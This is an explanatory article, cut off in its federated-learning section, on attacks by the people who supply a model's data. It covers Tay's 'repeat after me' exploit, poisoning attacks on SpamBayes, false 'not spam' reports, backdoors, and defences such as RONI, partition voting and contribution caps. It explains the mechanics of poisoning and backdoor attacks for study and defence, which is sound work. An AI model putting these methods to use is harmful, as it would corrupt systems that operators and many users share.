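# When the People Who Supply a Model's Data Are Its Adversaries

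## What an adversarial data contributor is

An adversarial data contributor is someone who attacks a machine learning system through a channel its operator has opened to them. The operator is the organisation that runs the model and decides which contributions it uses. A data contributor is anyone who supplies a deployed system with examples, labels, ratings, model updates, documents or prompts through such a channel. Many operators depend on these contributions. For example, a mail provider retrains its spam filter on the messages people report, and a chatbot company adjusts its model towards the answers people rate highly. Most contributors are honest, but an adversarial one uses the same permission to manipulate the system, extract something from it or otherwise exploit it. The best-known early case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

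### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated the speech of a young American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24. According to the project's website, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised on the same page that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

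Users started baiting Microsoft's chatbot Tay on its first day. A blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), pieced together the timeline from tweets and forum posts. The first thread about Tay on 4chan's /pol/ board, whose members enjoy provoking strangers, opened at 11:00, and for several hours their efforts produced more jokes than damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command: after the words "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board. Anyone could now make Microsoft's account publish any sentence, and people chose racist and antisemitic ones. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. The Verge searched through them and reported in *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) that many of the nastiest were copies of users' own words. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets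 and then took the bot offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study.

Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement reproduced in NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Two days after the launch, it apologised. In a passage that CNN quotes, it said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Exploring Possibility Space complained that the apology did not acknowledge the repeat function as the cause.

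Microsoft never published how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much Tay only repeated, and the company declined to give NPR any details of the algorithm. The best candidate for learned abuse is a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. When a user asked, in an otherwise unremarkable exchange, whether Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) took this as a sign that the bot had absorbed the trolls' language. The blog Exploring Possibility Space read the same sentence as the typical output of a program that strings together associations from a large body of text, which Tay could have produced without the trolls' influence. The blog's author, who also had no access to the code, had at first asserted that phrases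 fed in through the repeat function entered Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after looking for later tweets that reused them and finding none.

Even the promise that Tay would learn is ambiguous, because it could mean that the bot adapts to each user separately. Microsoft's website linked learning to making the experience "more personalized for you", and a Tay developer quoted in Walker (2016) described the bot improving in how it "can speak to you". Such a bot could use foul language with the person who taught it without using it with anyone else.

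This matters because Tay is well established in the literature as an example of data poisoning, which means supplying training data chosen to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack and describes it as updated in real time from its conversations. The public evidence does not establish that, but it does establish an attack that required no training, in which contributors sent Tay a permitted message and Tay made a public statement under Microsoft's name.

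A lesser-known chatbot is a clearer example than Tay of offensive behavior that a chatbot learned from users. Exploring Possibility Space reprints a comment from a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer traced the change through the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot had improved, partly because it had picked up words from other people, but it still lapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but the developer had the bot's logs, whereas nobody outside Microsoft has had Tay's.

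### How a deployed model takes in data

Operators that train models on data from their users do so in a loop. They collect data, filter it, train a model on what remains, test the model and release it. People's use of the new model then supplies the next batch of data. Each stage gives an adversary a chance to attack or the operator a chance to catch an adversary.

Filtering often covers only some of a model's data. Microsoft had described Tay's public data as "modeled, cleaned and filtered", but, as CNN noted, the same process did not seem to apply to what the bot picked up directly from strangers after launch.

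In training, a contributor's influence has a simple mathematical form. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the common procedure as a search for the model *f* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

The sum runs over all training examples. For each one, ℓ is the penalty when the model's answer *f*(*x*) differs from the recorded answer *y*. The second term, ρ, penalises complicated models, and λ sets how heavily. Unless the operator arranges otherwise, a saboteur's example that passes the filter counts as much as anyone else's. The method also assumes that future data will come from the same source as the training data. An adversary who controls part of either can break this assumption at will.

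Testing helps only if the test data are clean. If an operator tests a new model on a held-back portion of newly collected data, that portion may contain the same poison as the training data. It is safer to use a trusted test set, a collection of examples that the operator has checked and that contributors cannot alter. Even a trusted test set catches some attacks far better than others. An attack that ruins a model's general accuracy usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, but those figures barely change when an attack targets only a handful of chosen cases.

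The speed of the loop varies widely, and adversaries plan around it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident on VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify that family. The plan depended on the system updating continuously from new submissions.

The channels differ in what they carry and in where it ends up.

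| Channel | What the contributor supplies | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | An email, a photograph, a suspicious file | The training set, often with a label that someone else assigns |
| Labels | A verdict on an example, such as "spam" | The training set, as the right answer |
| Ratings | A thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies | Preference tuning, which makes favoured responses likelier |
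| Model updates | Changes to the model's parameters, worked out on the user's own device | A shared model that combines many people's updates |
| Fine-tuning files | Examples for adapting a hosted model | The customer's own version of that model |
| Public pages | Text or images on the open web | The training set of a large model, or the material a model reads while answering |
| Stored memory | Facts and instructions from earlier conversations | The model's input in later conversations |
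| Prompts | A question or an instruction | The model's answer, and on some services later training data |

Stored memory and prompts can cause harm without changing the model's parameters. The other channels usually cause harm through training, although a hostile web page can also cause harm as soon as a model reads it.

### Contributors, outsiders and employees

An outside attacker has no permitted way to put lasting data into the system, so they must break in, for instance with a stolen password, or probe the finished model for weaknesses. At the other extreme, a malicious employee may be able to rewrite the training code, alter the model's parameters or swap out the tests. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring the risk of attacks on machine learning systems, has a system's owner fill in a separate questionnaire for each kind of adversary, such as an employee,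 customer or external attacker, because their capabilities, knowledge and aims may differ.

An operator can lock out intruders, and it can identify its employees, limit their access and dismiss them. These measures don't suit data contributors, because the operator invited them, often without knowing who they are, and needs their data.

A system that learns from contributed data also keeps what adversaries send. A spammer who disguises a message well enough to pass a filter gets that one message delivered. If the same message enters the training set as an example of legitimate mail, it slightly influences every decision the filter makes until the operator finds it and retrains the filter. Because many people usually share one model, the harm can reach users who have never had any contact with the adversary. Fine-tuning files and stored memory are partial exceptions, because they initially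 affect only one customer's model or one person's account.

Malicious data is hard to tell from honest mistakes. People mislabel things, rate carelessly and upload strange files without meaning harm, and a wrong label looks the same in the database whether it came from a tired volunteer or a saboteur. Backdoors can be just as hard to identify. A backdoor is behaviour that an adversary plants in a model and that appears only with a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small mark on an image. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that backdoors cannot be told apart from features that occur naturally in the data unless the defender makes some further assumption about the attack. One workable assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but a careful adversary may try to make that assumption false.

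The operator must therefore choose whom to exclude, and excluding people loses honest data. A filter strict enough to stop most saboteurs will also discard the work of people who write in a dialect, hold a minority opinion or own an unusual camera. Zo, Microsoft's successor to Tay, is a crude example of this tradeoff. It shut down conversations about politics and religion, and IEEE Spectrum reports that it would leave altogether if someone kept pressing. This blocked one kind of abuse, but also every civil conversation on those subjects. Barreno and colleagues write that making learning algorithms more robust against the worst attacks will generally make them less effective on average.

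A user who only sends prompts is a borderline case, because the prompts may never enter a training set and the attack can look just like an outsider probing a finished model. There are still good reasons to count such users as contributors. They act through an account or interface that the operator provides, and the service has to take in their text to work. On many services that text may also become stored memory or training data, so the boundary between asking and contributing depends on a setting in the operator's software. The attacker may also be after other contributors' data, which the model absorbed earlier. But someone who downloads a model and attacks their own copy is an outside attacker, because they have put nothing into anyone's running system.

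### Two ways to classify the attacks

Barreno and colleagues draw the most important distinction here, between *causative* and *exploratory* attacks. A causative attack influences learning through control over training data, while an exploratory attack exploits the finished model's existing mistakes without affecting training. They describe both as games in which the defender first picks a training procedure. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses only the inputs that the trained model will face. In the causative game, the attacker also shapes the training data, and so has some influence over the model itself.

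Attacks can also be classified in two other ways, each independent of the first. An attack on *integrity* gets something harmful past the system, while an attack on *availability* makes the system reject what it should accept. An attack may also be *targeted* at a particular input or *indiscriminate* across a broad class of them. Together, the three divisions give eight combinations, though the authors treat each division as a spectrum, especially the last.

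Two attacks on early network defences, both described in the survey, show how causative attacks can mislead a learner that is working as designed. Polygraph learned to recognise malicious software by finding features common to its samples. In the "red herring" attack, the adversary adds a spurious feature to every malicious sample used in training. Polygraph learns to treat that feature as necessary for detection, so it misses the real attack, which the adversary launches without it. The "allergy" attack on a similar program, Autograph, targets availability. A machine scans the network to make itself look infected, then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to a chosen resource. Autograph learns to block that pattern, and honest users lose access to the resource.

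NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by goal and by capability. For systems that classify or predict, it lists three goals: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Availability and integrity are close to the older terms, although integrity is wider here and covers any output made to serve the attacker's purpose. Compromising privacy means learning about the training data or the model itself. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, in which a user gets around restrictions that the operator placed on the model's output.

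The taxonomy's capabilities map onto the channels. People who submit examples have *training data control*, though often with what the taxonomy calls a *label limit*, because something else determines the label, as antivirus signatures do for many malware samples. People who send updates to a shared model or use a public fine-tuning service have *model control*. Someone who edits a page that a model will read while answering has *resource control*, which is also the closest match for stored memory. Everyone who can send a prompt has *query access*. *Source code control*, the power to alter the learning software or the libraries it uses, is held by employees and suppliers. The taxonomy also grades attackers' knowledge of the system, from full to almost none. Contributors usually know little, but that did not stop the people who attacked Tay. Exploring Possibility Space found no sign that they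 knew anything about the bot's inner workings before one of them discovered the command.

### How much data an attack needs

A poisoning budget is the amount of data an adversary controls. Researchers state it as a share of the training set or as a count of examples, and the same attack can look very different depending on which they use.

Suppose 100,000 honest users each supply ten examples, a million in all. One adversary opens 1,000 accounts and supplies ten hostile examples from each. The adversary's budget is 10,000 examples, or about 0.99% of the 1,010,000 total. If the service grows until honest users supply ten million examples, the same 10,000 make up about 0.1%. That growth makes the service safer if the attack requires a certain share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of examples.

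Damage to overall accuracy depends on the share of training examples the adversary controls. Barreno and colleagues cite a bound that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. Under this bound, an adversary with arbitrary control over a share β of the examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate down to ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1%, that share is 0.99%, exactly the budget above. For example, if two candidate rules disagree on 1% of ordinary cases, about 10,000 of the million honest examples fall where they disagree, and only these are evidence of which rule is right. If an adversary adds 10,000 examples pointing the other way, the learner has equal evidence for both rules.

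Staying under the bound does not make a model safe. The bound describes a worst case within one theory of learning, and many adversaries do not care about overall accuracy. Someone who wants to change the model's verdict on a single small shop has to outweigh only the honest examples about that shop. If there are 200 of those among the million, a few hundred hostile ones may be enough, and they remain enough after the service has grown tenfold unless the number of honest examples about the shop grows too. Vassilev and colleagues likewise report that attacks on a subgroup within the data need a number of poisoned samples proportional to the subgroup's size. If a backdoor's trigger is so rare that it never appears in honest data, the adversary has no honest evidence to outweigh, whatever behavior they attach to the trigger.

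The example also depends on the 1,000 accounts. Many operators limit how much any one contributor can count in training, and with a limit of ten examples a single person controls a hundred-thousandth of the data. An adversary can get round that limit by running many fake accounts, which the literature calls Sybils. The limit then applies to each account rather than each person, so the adversary's budget depends on what it costs to open an account and keep it looking active. A crowd of real people can have the same effect, as the users of 4chan did. To the operator, 1,000 accounts that agree with each other might be one saboteur, an organised campaign, or 1,000 people who happen to share an opinion, and better identity checking settles the matter only if they are one saboteur.

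Operators have three broad kinds of defence. Input validation means checking a contribution before the system trains on it, stores it or answers it. Monitoring means watching contributors, data and successive versions of the model for signs of attack. Robust training means using learning methods that limit the damage from a minority of bad data, for example by training several models on separate portions of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

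How well any of these works depends on the channel, and channels differ in five ways. The first is what the contributor controls, which may be the example, its label, both, or only a question put to the model. The second is how much data the attack needs, and whether a single account could supply it. The third is how soon the attack takes effect. Tay's repeat function worked in seconds, whereas poisoned data in a training set has no effect until the next round of training, which gives the operator time to look for it. The fourth is who is harmed, which may be the adversary's own account, other users, other contributors or the operator. The fifth is what the operator can see. Tay's abuse was public from the first tweet, but a model update computed on someone's phone may reach the operator as only a long list of numbers.

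## Spam filters that learn from users' mail and reports

A spam filter that learns gets its data from two groups of people. Senders supply the messages, and anyone who knows an address can send one. Recipients supply labels when they press "report spam" or "not spam". Adversaries can belong to either group. Researchers have studied hostile senders most closely on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. The evidence on false reports comes from Gmail and another large webmail provider.

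*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that runs one copy of SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it regularly, for example weekly, on the mail they receive. The adversary can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the organisation always labels the adversary's messages as spam. The attack works even though these labels are correct, because the filter also learns from every ordinary word the spam contains.

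### How 101 messages change a word's score

SpamBayes first gives each word *w* a raw spam score between 0 and 1:

*P*(*w*) = *H* × *s*(*w*) / [*H* × *s*(*w*) + *S* × *h*(*w*)]

Here *H* and *S* are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training set, and *h*(*w*) and *s*(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. A word scores 0 if it has appeared only in legitimate mail and 1 if it has appeared only in spam.

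Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "subcontractor" appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam, so it scores 0. An adversary now sends 101 messages that contain it, and the organisation trains on them as spam. *S* rises to 5,101 and *s*(*w*) to 101, which gives:

5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 10) = 505,000 / 556,010 ≈ 0.91

The word has gone from good evidence of legitimate mail to good evidence of spam. The same 101 messages have little effect on a common word. The score of a word that appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 1,500 spam messages rises only from 0.375 to 0.386, because the adversary has to outweigh thousands of genuine examples instead of ten.

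Two further steps in SpamBayes make this worse. First, the filter pulls each word's raw score towards a neutral starting value, most strongly for words it has rarely seen. After the attack, 111 training messages contain "subcontractor", so the filter pulls the false score less than it pulled the true one. Second, when SpamBayes judges a new message, it uses at most the 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any word scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. Rare words tend to have the extreme scores, and their scores are also the easiest to change.

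SpamBayes combines the chosen words into one score per message using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of independent statistical tests. By default, it accepts messages that score 0.15 or less, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". A message with strong evidence both for and against being spam scores near 0.5, so an attack that shifts only some of a message's words often makes the filter unsure. This is almost as bad for the user as a wrong classification, since they must either search another folder for real mail or read the unsorted messages in their inbox.

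### Dictionary and focused attacks

Under this scoring method, adding a word to an attack message does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never makes a later message look less like spam. An adversary who knows nothing about the victim should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried this *dictionary attack* with a 98,568-word English dictionary and with the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

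Researchers tested the attacks on real mail from a public research collection, much of it from the energy company Enron, with a training set of 10,000 messages. When 101 Usenet attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most people would switch off a filter that did this, and the spammer's ordinary advertisements would then reach them.

The adversary's share of the text was much larger than 1%, because each attack message was very long. At 204 messages, about 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or roughly 86% of the text the filter trained on. An operator could therefore weaken the attack by limiting how many words the filter trains on from any one message.

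Such a limit would do little against the *focused attack*, which needs only the words of one expected message. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid filtered out could send spam containing the rival's name, its products and its staff's names. Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 legitimate messages and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. They describe this as 16% of the original set, but it is 6%. When the adversary correctly guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

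Barreno and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the experiment in 2010 with 35 attacks on training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which the adversary controlled 1%. When the adversary guessed 30% of the words, the filter now failed to recognise 70% of the targets as legitimate, although it marked most of these as unsure and only 5% as spam. When the adversary knew every word, the filter marked none of the targets as legitimate and 86% as spam.

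Both attacks block good mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009), in *Misleading learners*, added an attack that brings spam into the victim's inbox, for an adversary who can also get messages into the training set as legitimate mail. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words appear cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will let the spam through.

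### Reject On Negative Impact

The attacks work because training on certain messages makes the filter worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed to measure that harm for each message before training on it. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing pool as a small training set, and another 50 as a test set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the suspect message.
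3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new random samples, five times in all, and take the average.
5. Discard the suspect message if the average harm is too large.

The training sets are tiny so that a single bad message has a visible effect. In the first trial, each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those numbers separated the two groups perfectly.

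The larger test by Barreno and colleagues confirmed that the defence catches every dictionary attack message, but it also wrongly discarded 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. After this pruning, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, but it caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, apparently because some of the discarded messages had been making it less accurate. The defence, in their unoptimised version, made training take about a hundred times as long. They also warn that it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these differ from the spam the filter has already been trained on.

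The defence mostly fails against focused attacks. It removed only 7% of attack messages when the adversary had guessed 10% of the target message's words, and 25% when the adversary knew them all. In the second case, 79% of target messages were still not classified as legitimate. The defence misses these attacks because its test set consists of past mail, while the attack affects one future message that may resemble none of it. For example, an attack message about a rival's bid does no measurable harm to the classification of 50 test messages about lunch and expenses.

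A version of the defence adds the target to the test set, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this requires the defender to know in advance which cases the adversary wants the model to get wrong. That may be realistic for a company with one critical tender, but not for a mail provider with millions of users.

Even with the right target, the defence could miss some attacks because it tests messages one at a time. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) introduced StingRay, an attack whose poisoned examples each do little harm and change the model's verdict only when it trains on many of them. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, for instance, StingRay takes harmless apps and adds to each about ten of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. The adversary does not control how these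 altered apps are labelled, but they usually still pass as harmless. The researchers submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, a file-checking service, and 89% of the 11,847 whose originals it had rated harmless were still rated harmless.

### What any learner can guarantee

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how well any learning method can withstand focused attacks. In their model, the adversary sees the whole training set and the one case the learner will judge, then changes up to a share η of the training examples. The limit depends on η and on *d*, the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the learner's rules are. It is the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible combination.

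If one of the available rules is always right, the best learner's error is about *d*η, as Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022. This is rarely true of mail, because people disagree about whether a given newsletter is spam. When no rule is always right, the best possible guarantee is an error about √(*d*η) higher than that of the best rule. If *d* = 100 and an adversary controls 0.01% of the data, the error is about 1% in the first case and about 10 percentage points above the best rule's in the second, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

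The proof starts with a learner that sees a series of past coin tosses, some of which the adversary has altered, and must predict one more toss that the adversary has already seen. Suppose the coin is fair and there are 10,000 past tosses. The number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000. If the learner always predicts the more common side, an adversary who can change 200 tosses, or 2%, can almost always make the wrong side more common. The learner will then be wrong nearly every time, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time.

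The learner does much better if it predicts at random, with a probability of heads that rises gradually with the share of heads in the tosses. For example, the probability could rise in a straight line from 0 when 36% of tosses are heads to 1 when 64% are. Changing 2% of the tosses then moves the probability by only about seven percentage points. A much gentler slope would make the learner guess badly on coins that really are biased, and this trade-off produces the square root. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that, when no rule is perfect, an adversary can push the error of any learner that does not use randomness close to 100%. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomized learner can achieve the square-root guarantee, even if the adversary sees the random choices in advance.

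More data does not remove the limit if the adversary's share stays the same, and flexible models reach it at a small share. A filter that adds up separate weights for 50,000 words has a VC dimension of 50,001, so the general guarantee becomes useless once an adversary controls about one example in 50,000. These worst-case results assume the hardest possible data and an adversary who can rewrite honest people's examples, whereas a spammer can usually only add new ones. A real filter may perform far better, but its designers cannot promise that it will classify a particular message correctly just because the adversary's share is small.

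### False reports at Gmail

Unlike the SpamBayes adversary, recipients can choose how a message is labeled. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's own work against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many accounts were involved or whether any attempt changed how the filter classified mail.

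In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The false votes let the sending addresses operate for longer. By looking for clusters of accounts, the researchers identified 1.1 million that were probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Checking identities at sign-up does not exclude hijacked accounts, because each has a real owner and an honest history.

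Large providers also train on far more data than laboratory experiments typically use. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests attacks on a spam collection of 4,601 messages, among other datasets, with poison added at between 5% and 20% of the training set. Five percent of that collection is 230 messages. To reach the same share at a provider that trains on millions of reports, an attacker would need a very large number of accounts, or a few accounts that the provider allows to report without limit.

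Adversaries also use reports against innocent people. Bursztein writes that a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to bring down the CNN app's rating in Apple's and Google's app stores. Sellers on black markets discuss how to get Google's systems to penalise a competitor. Some adversaries buy fake likes for strangers' photographs, either to hide which account they want to promote or to get the strangers punished. Bursztein therefore advises operators to judge whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before it leads to a penalty, and not to assume that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it.

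### Caps, comparisons and trusted tests

Bursztein recommends three measures against false reports that aim to shift the filter itself. The first limits each user's influence. An operator can set a maximum number of examples per user, called a contribution cap, or give each further report from the same user less weight. For example, if a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, 1,000 reports from one account count about as much as 7.5 reports from separate accounts.

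Attackers can get round a cap, like any limit per person, by buying fake accounts. Bursztein considers the widespread use of limits on accounts and internet addresses a major reason for the growth of forums that sell both. A cap is still worth having because it keeps a person with one account from doing much damage, but the operator also needs to detect accounts that work together.

Operators can also compare each new model with the old one before it takes over. In a *dark launch*, the operator runs both on the same live traffic but acts only on the old model's verdicts. If the new model accepts 40,000 messages a day that the old one blocked, engineers can look at those messages and at the reports behind the change. The comparison does not show which model is right, because spam changes and a good new model should sometimes disagree with the old one. A patient adversary could also spread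 an attack over many releases so that each change is small. Comparing the new model with one from several months earlier would make this slow drift easier to notice.

Finally, Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a trusted test set of known attacks and normal content that a model must classify accurately before release. A filter damaged by a dictionary attack would fail this test, but one altered by a focused attack would probably pass, because the dataset is unlikely to include the target message.

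### Voting among separately trained models

Input checks and release tests both depend on noticing the attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of an attack even if nobody notices it. The method divides the training set into many separate partitions, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula, or *hash function*, assigns each example to a partition using only the example's own content, so one added example enters only one partition and can change at most one vote.

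Suppose 1,001 models vote on a message, and 700 classify it as legitimate and 301 as spam. Each corrupted partition can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 399 by two. After 199 corrupted partitions, the message would still be classified as legitimate by at least 501 votes to 500, but corrupting one more could reverse the result. The operator can calculate this margin for every message without knowing anything about the attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

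In the original method, the margin is measured in examples rather than people, so a single contributor with 200 well-placed examples could exhaust it. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by assigning contributors to partitions by permanent user ID, so that all of an account's examples go to the same partition. It was designed for shared models trained on users' devices, where operators also limit model updates, but an operator could sort spam reports in the same way. In one experiment with 1,000 contributors in 500 partitions, the method provably labeled at least 81% of handwritten digits in a standard test correctly, whatever 100 malicious contributors did.

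Fake accounts weaken the guarantee. In the example above, 199 accounts cannot reverse the 700 to 301 vote, but 200 accounts in 200 different partitions might. If an adversary opens 1,000 accounts and the hash function assigns them at random, they will land in about 633 of the 1,001 partitions on average. In a service with 100,000 honest contributors, each partition would have about 100 honest people for every fake account, so most of the models might still vote correctly. But the operator can no longer prove that they will, which was the main reason to use the method.

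Each email has a sender and a recipient, and the operator can partition the data by either. If the operator assigns data by recipient, all of one account's false reports stay in one partition, but a single spammer can still send a dictionary attack to people in every partition. If the operator assigns data by sender, the spammer needs many sending addresses to reach every partition, but these are often cheaper than established accounts. An operator that faces both false reports and dictionary attacks would have to limit the influence of both recipients and senders.

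Partitioning also lowers accuracy, since each model trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this loss on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column below gives the number of added or removed training examples that the predictions for at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

| Training set | Partitions | Accuracy without attack | Examples withstood |
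|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn something useful about digits from only 20 examples, and voting among the models corrects many of their mistakes. For photographs, more partitions made the models so weak that both accuracy and protection fell. This limit may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

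The trade-off is much better when adversaries can change only the labels. Every model can then learn the data's general structure from all the examples without their labels, and the operator needs to partition only the labels. With 1,000 partitions of the photographs, this version kept 89% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. It suits a service in which users vote on trustworthy material better than it suits spam filtering, because spammers write many of the messages as well as voting on them.

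### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

Web firewalls now face much the same problem as spam filters. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website, and most look for the signatures of known attacks. *WAPP* (2026), from the Cairo security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, describes a system that instead learns what normal input looks like in each field of a form and blocks everything else. Every visitor to the website therefore supplies data to the system. An adversary can send malicious requests that the existing signatures miss, so that the system learns to treat the characters in them as normal.

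A few poisoned requests can make a system let attacks through if it trusts all traffic equally. The system learned a rule from 990 honest requests to the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website, and without poison that rule blocked all ten test attacks. With 0.2% poison, or about two requests, the learned rule let through 17% of attacks on average. At 0.5% it let through half, and at 1% all of them. The poisoned rules still accepted every legitimate username in the test, so an operator who checked only for complaints from honest users would have seen nothing wrong. A trusted test set for such a system needs to include attacks as well as normal traffic.

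The proposed defence filters the training data using seven signals and needs no data known to be clean. Some signals concern individual requests, such as whether existing signatures flagged them and whether the website responded successfully. Others set the minimum evidence needed before the system writes a rule for a field, such as 50 requests from 50 internet addresses over 12 hours. In a test with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, using all seven signals reduced the share of attacks that got through from 35% to 9%. The researchers' overall resilience score, which also counts how many rules admit at least one attack, rose from 53% to 90%.

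A limit of 30 requests per address, the signal most like a contribution cap, did not help against any attacker the researchers tested. The most useful signal was a frequency floor, under which a rule permits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values in that field. In a simulated attack from 60 addresses lasting more than 12 hours, the requests met the requirements for addresses and time, but the target character never appeared in more than half of the values, so the floor kept it out. No test attack got through. Extra addresses do not defeat this defence unless they also supply most of the traffic to the field.

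The floor also blocks legitimate input. In tests, the default filter blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames on the practice site and every legitimate comment in a free-text field on another test application. In another example, the system rejected the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few other comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark. With the floor lowered to 10%, the filter accepted all 43 legitimate usernames in a separate test and still blocked all 13 attacks. But at that setting an adversary needs to put a character into only a tenth of the values, instead of nine-tenths, to get it allowed, and the researchers did not test the lower floor against poisoning.

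## Shared models trained on users' own devices

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people type, but few people would let a company collect their private messages. Federated learning trains a model on such text without collecting it. Each phone trains its own copy of the model on its owner's typing and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank as examples of its use.

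The operator of a federated keyboard sees only the numerical model updates that phones send, whereas the operator of a spam filter can read a suspicious message before training on it. An adversary who controls a phone can send any numbers they like.

### How the server combines updates

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server chooses some of the phones and sends them the current shared model.
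2. Each chosen phone trains its copy on its owner's text.
3. Each phone sends back its *update*, the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as:

*G*′ = *G* + (η/*n*) × Σ (*L*ᵢ − *G*)

Here *G* is the current shared model, *G*′ is the next one, and *L*ᵢ is the model that phone *i* trained. The sum runs over the phones in the round, *n* is the number of phones in the whole system, and η sets how far each round moves the shared model. If *m* phones take part and η equals *n*/*m*, the next model is the average of their models.

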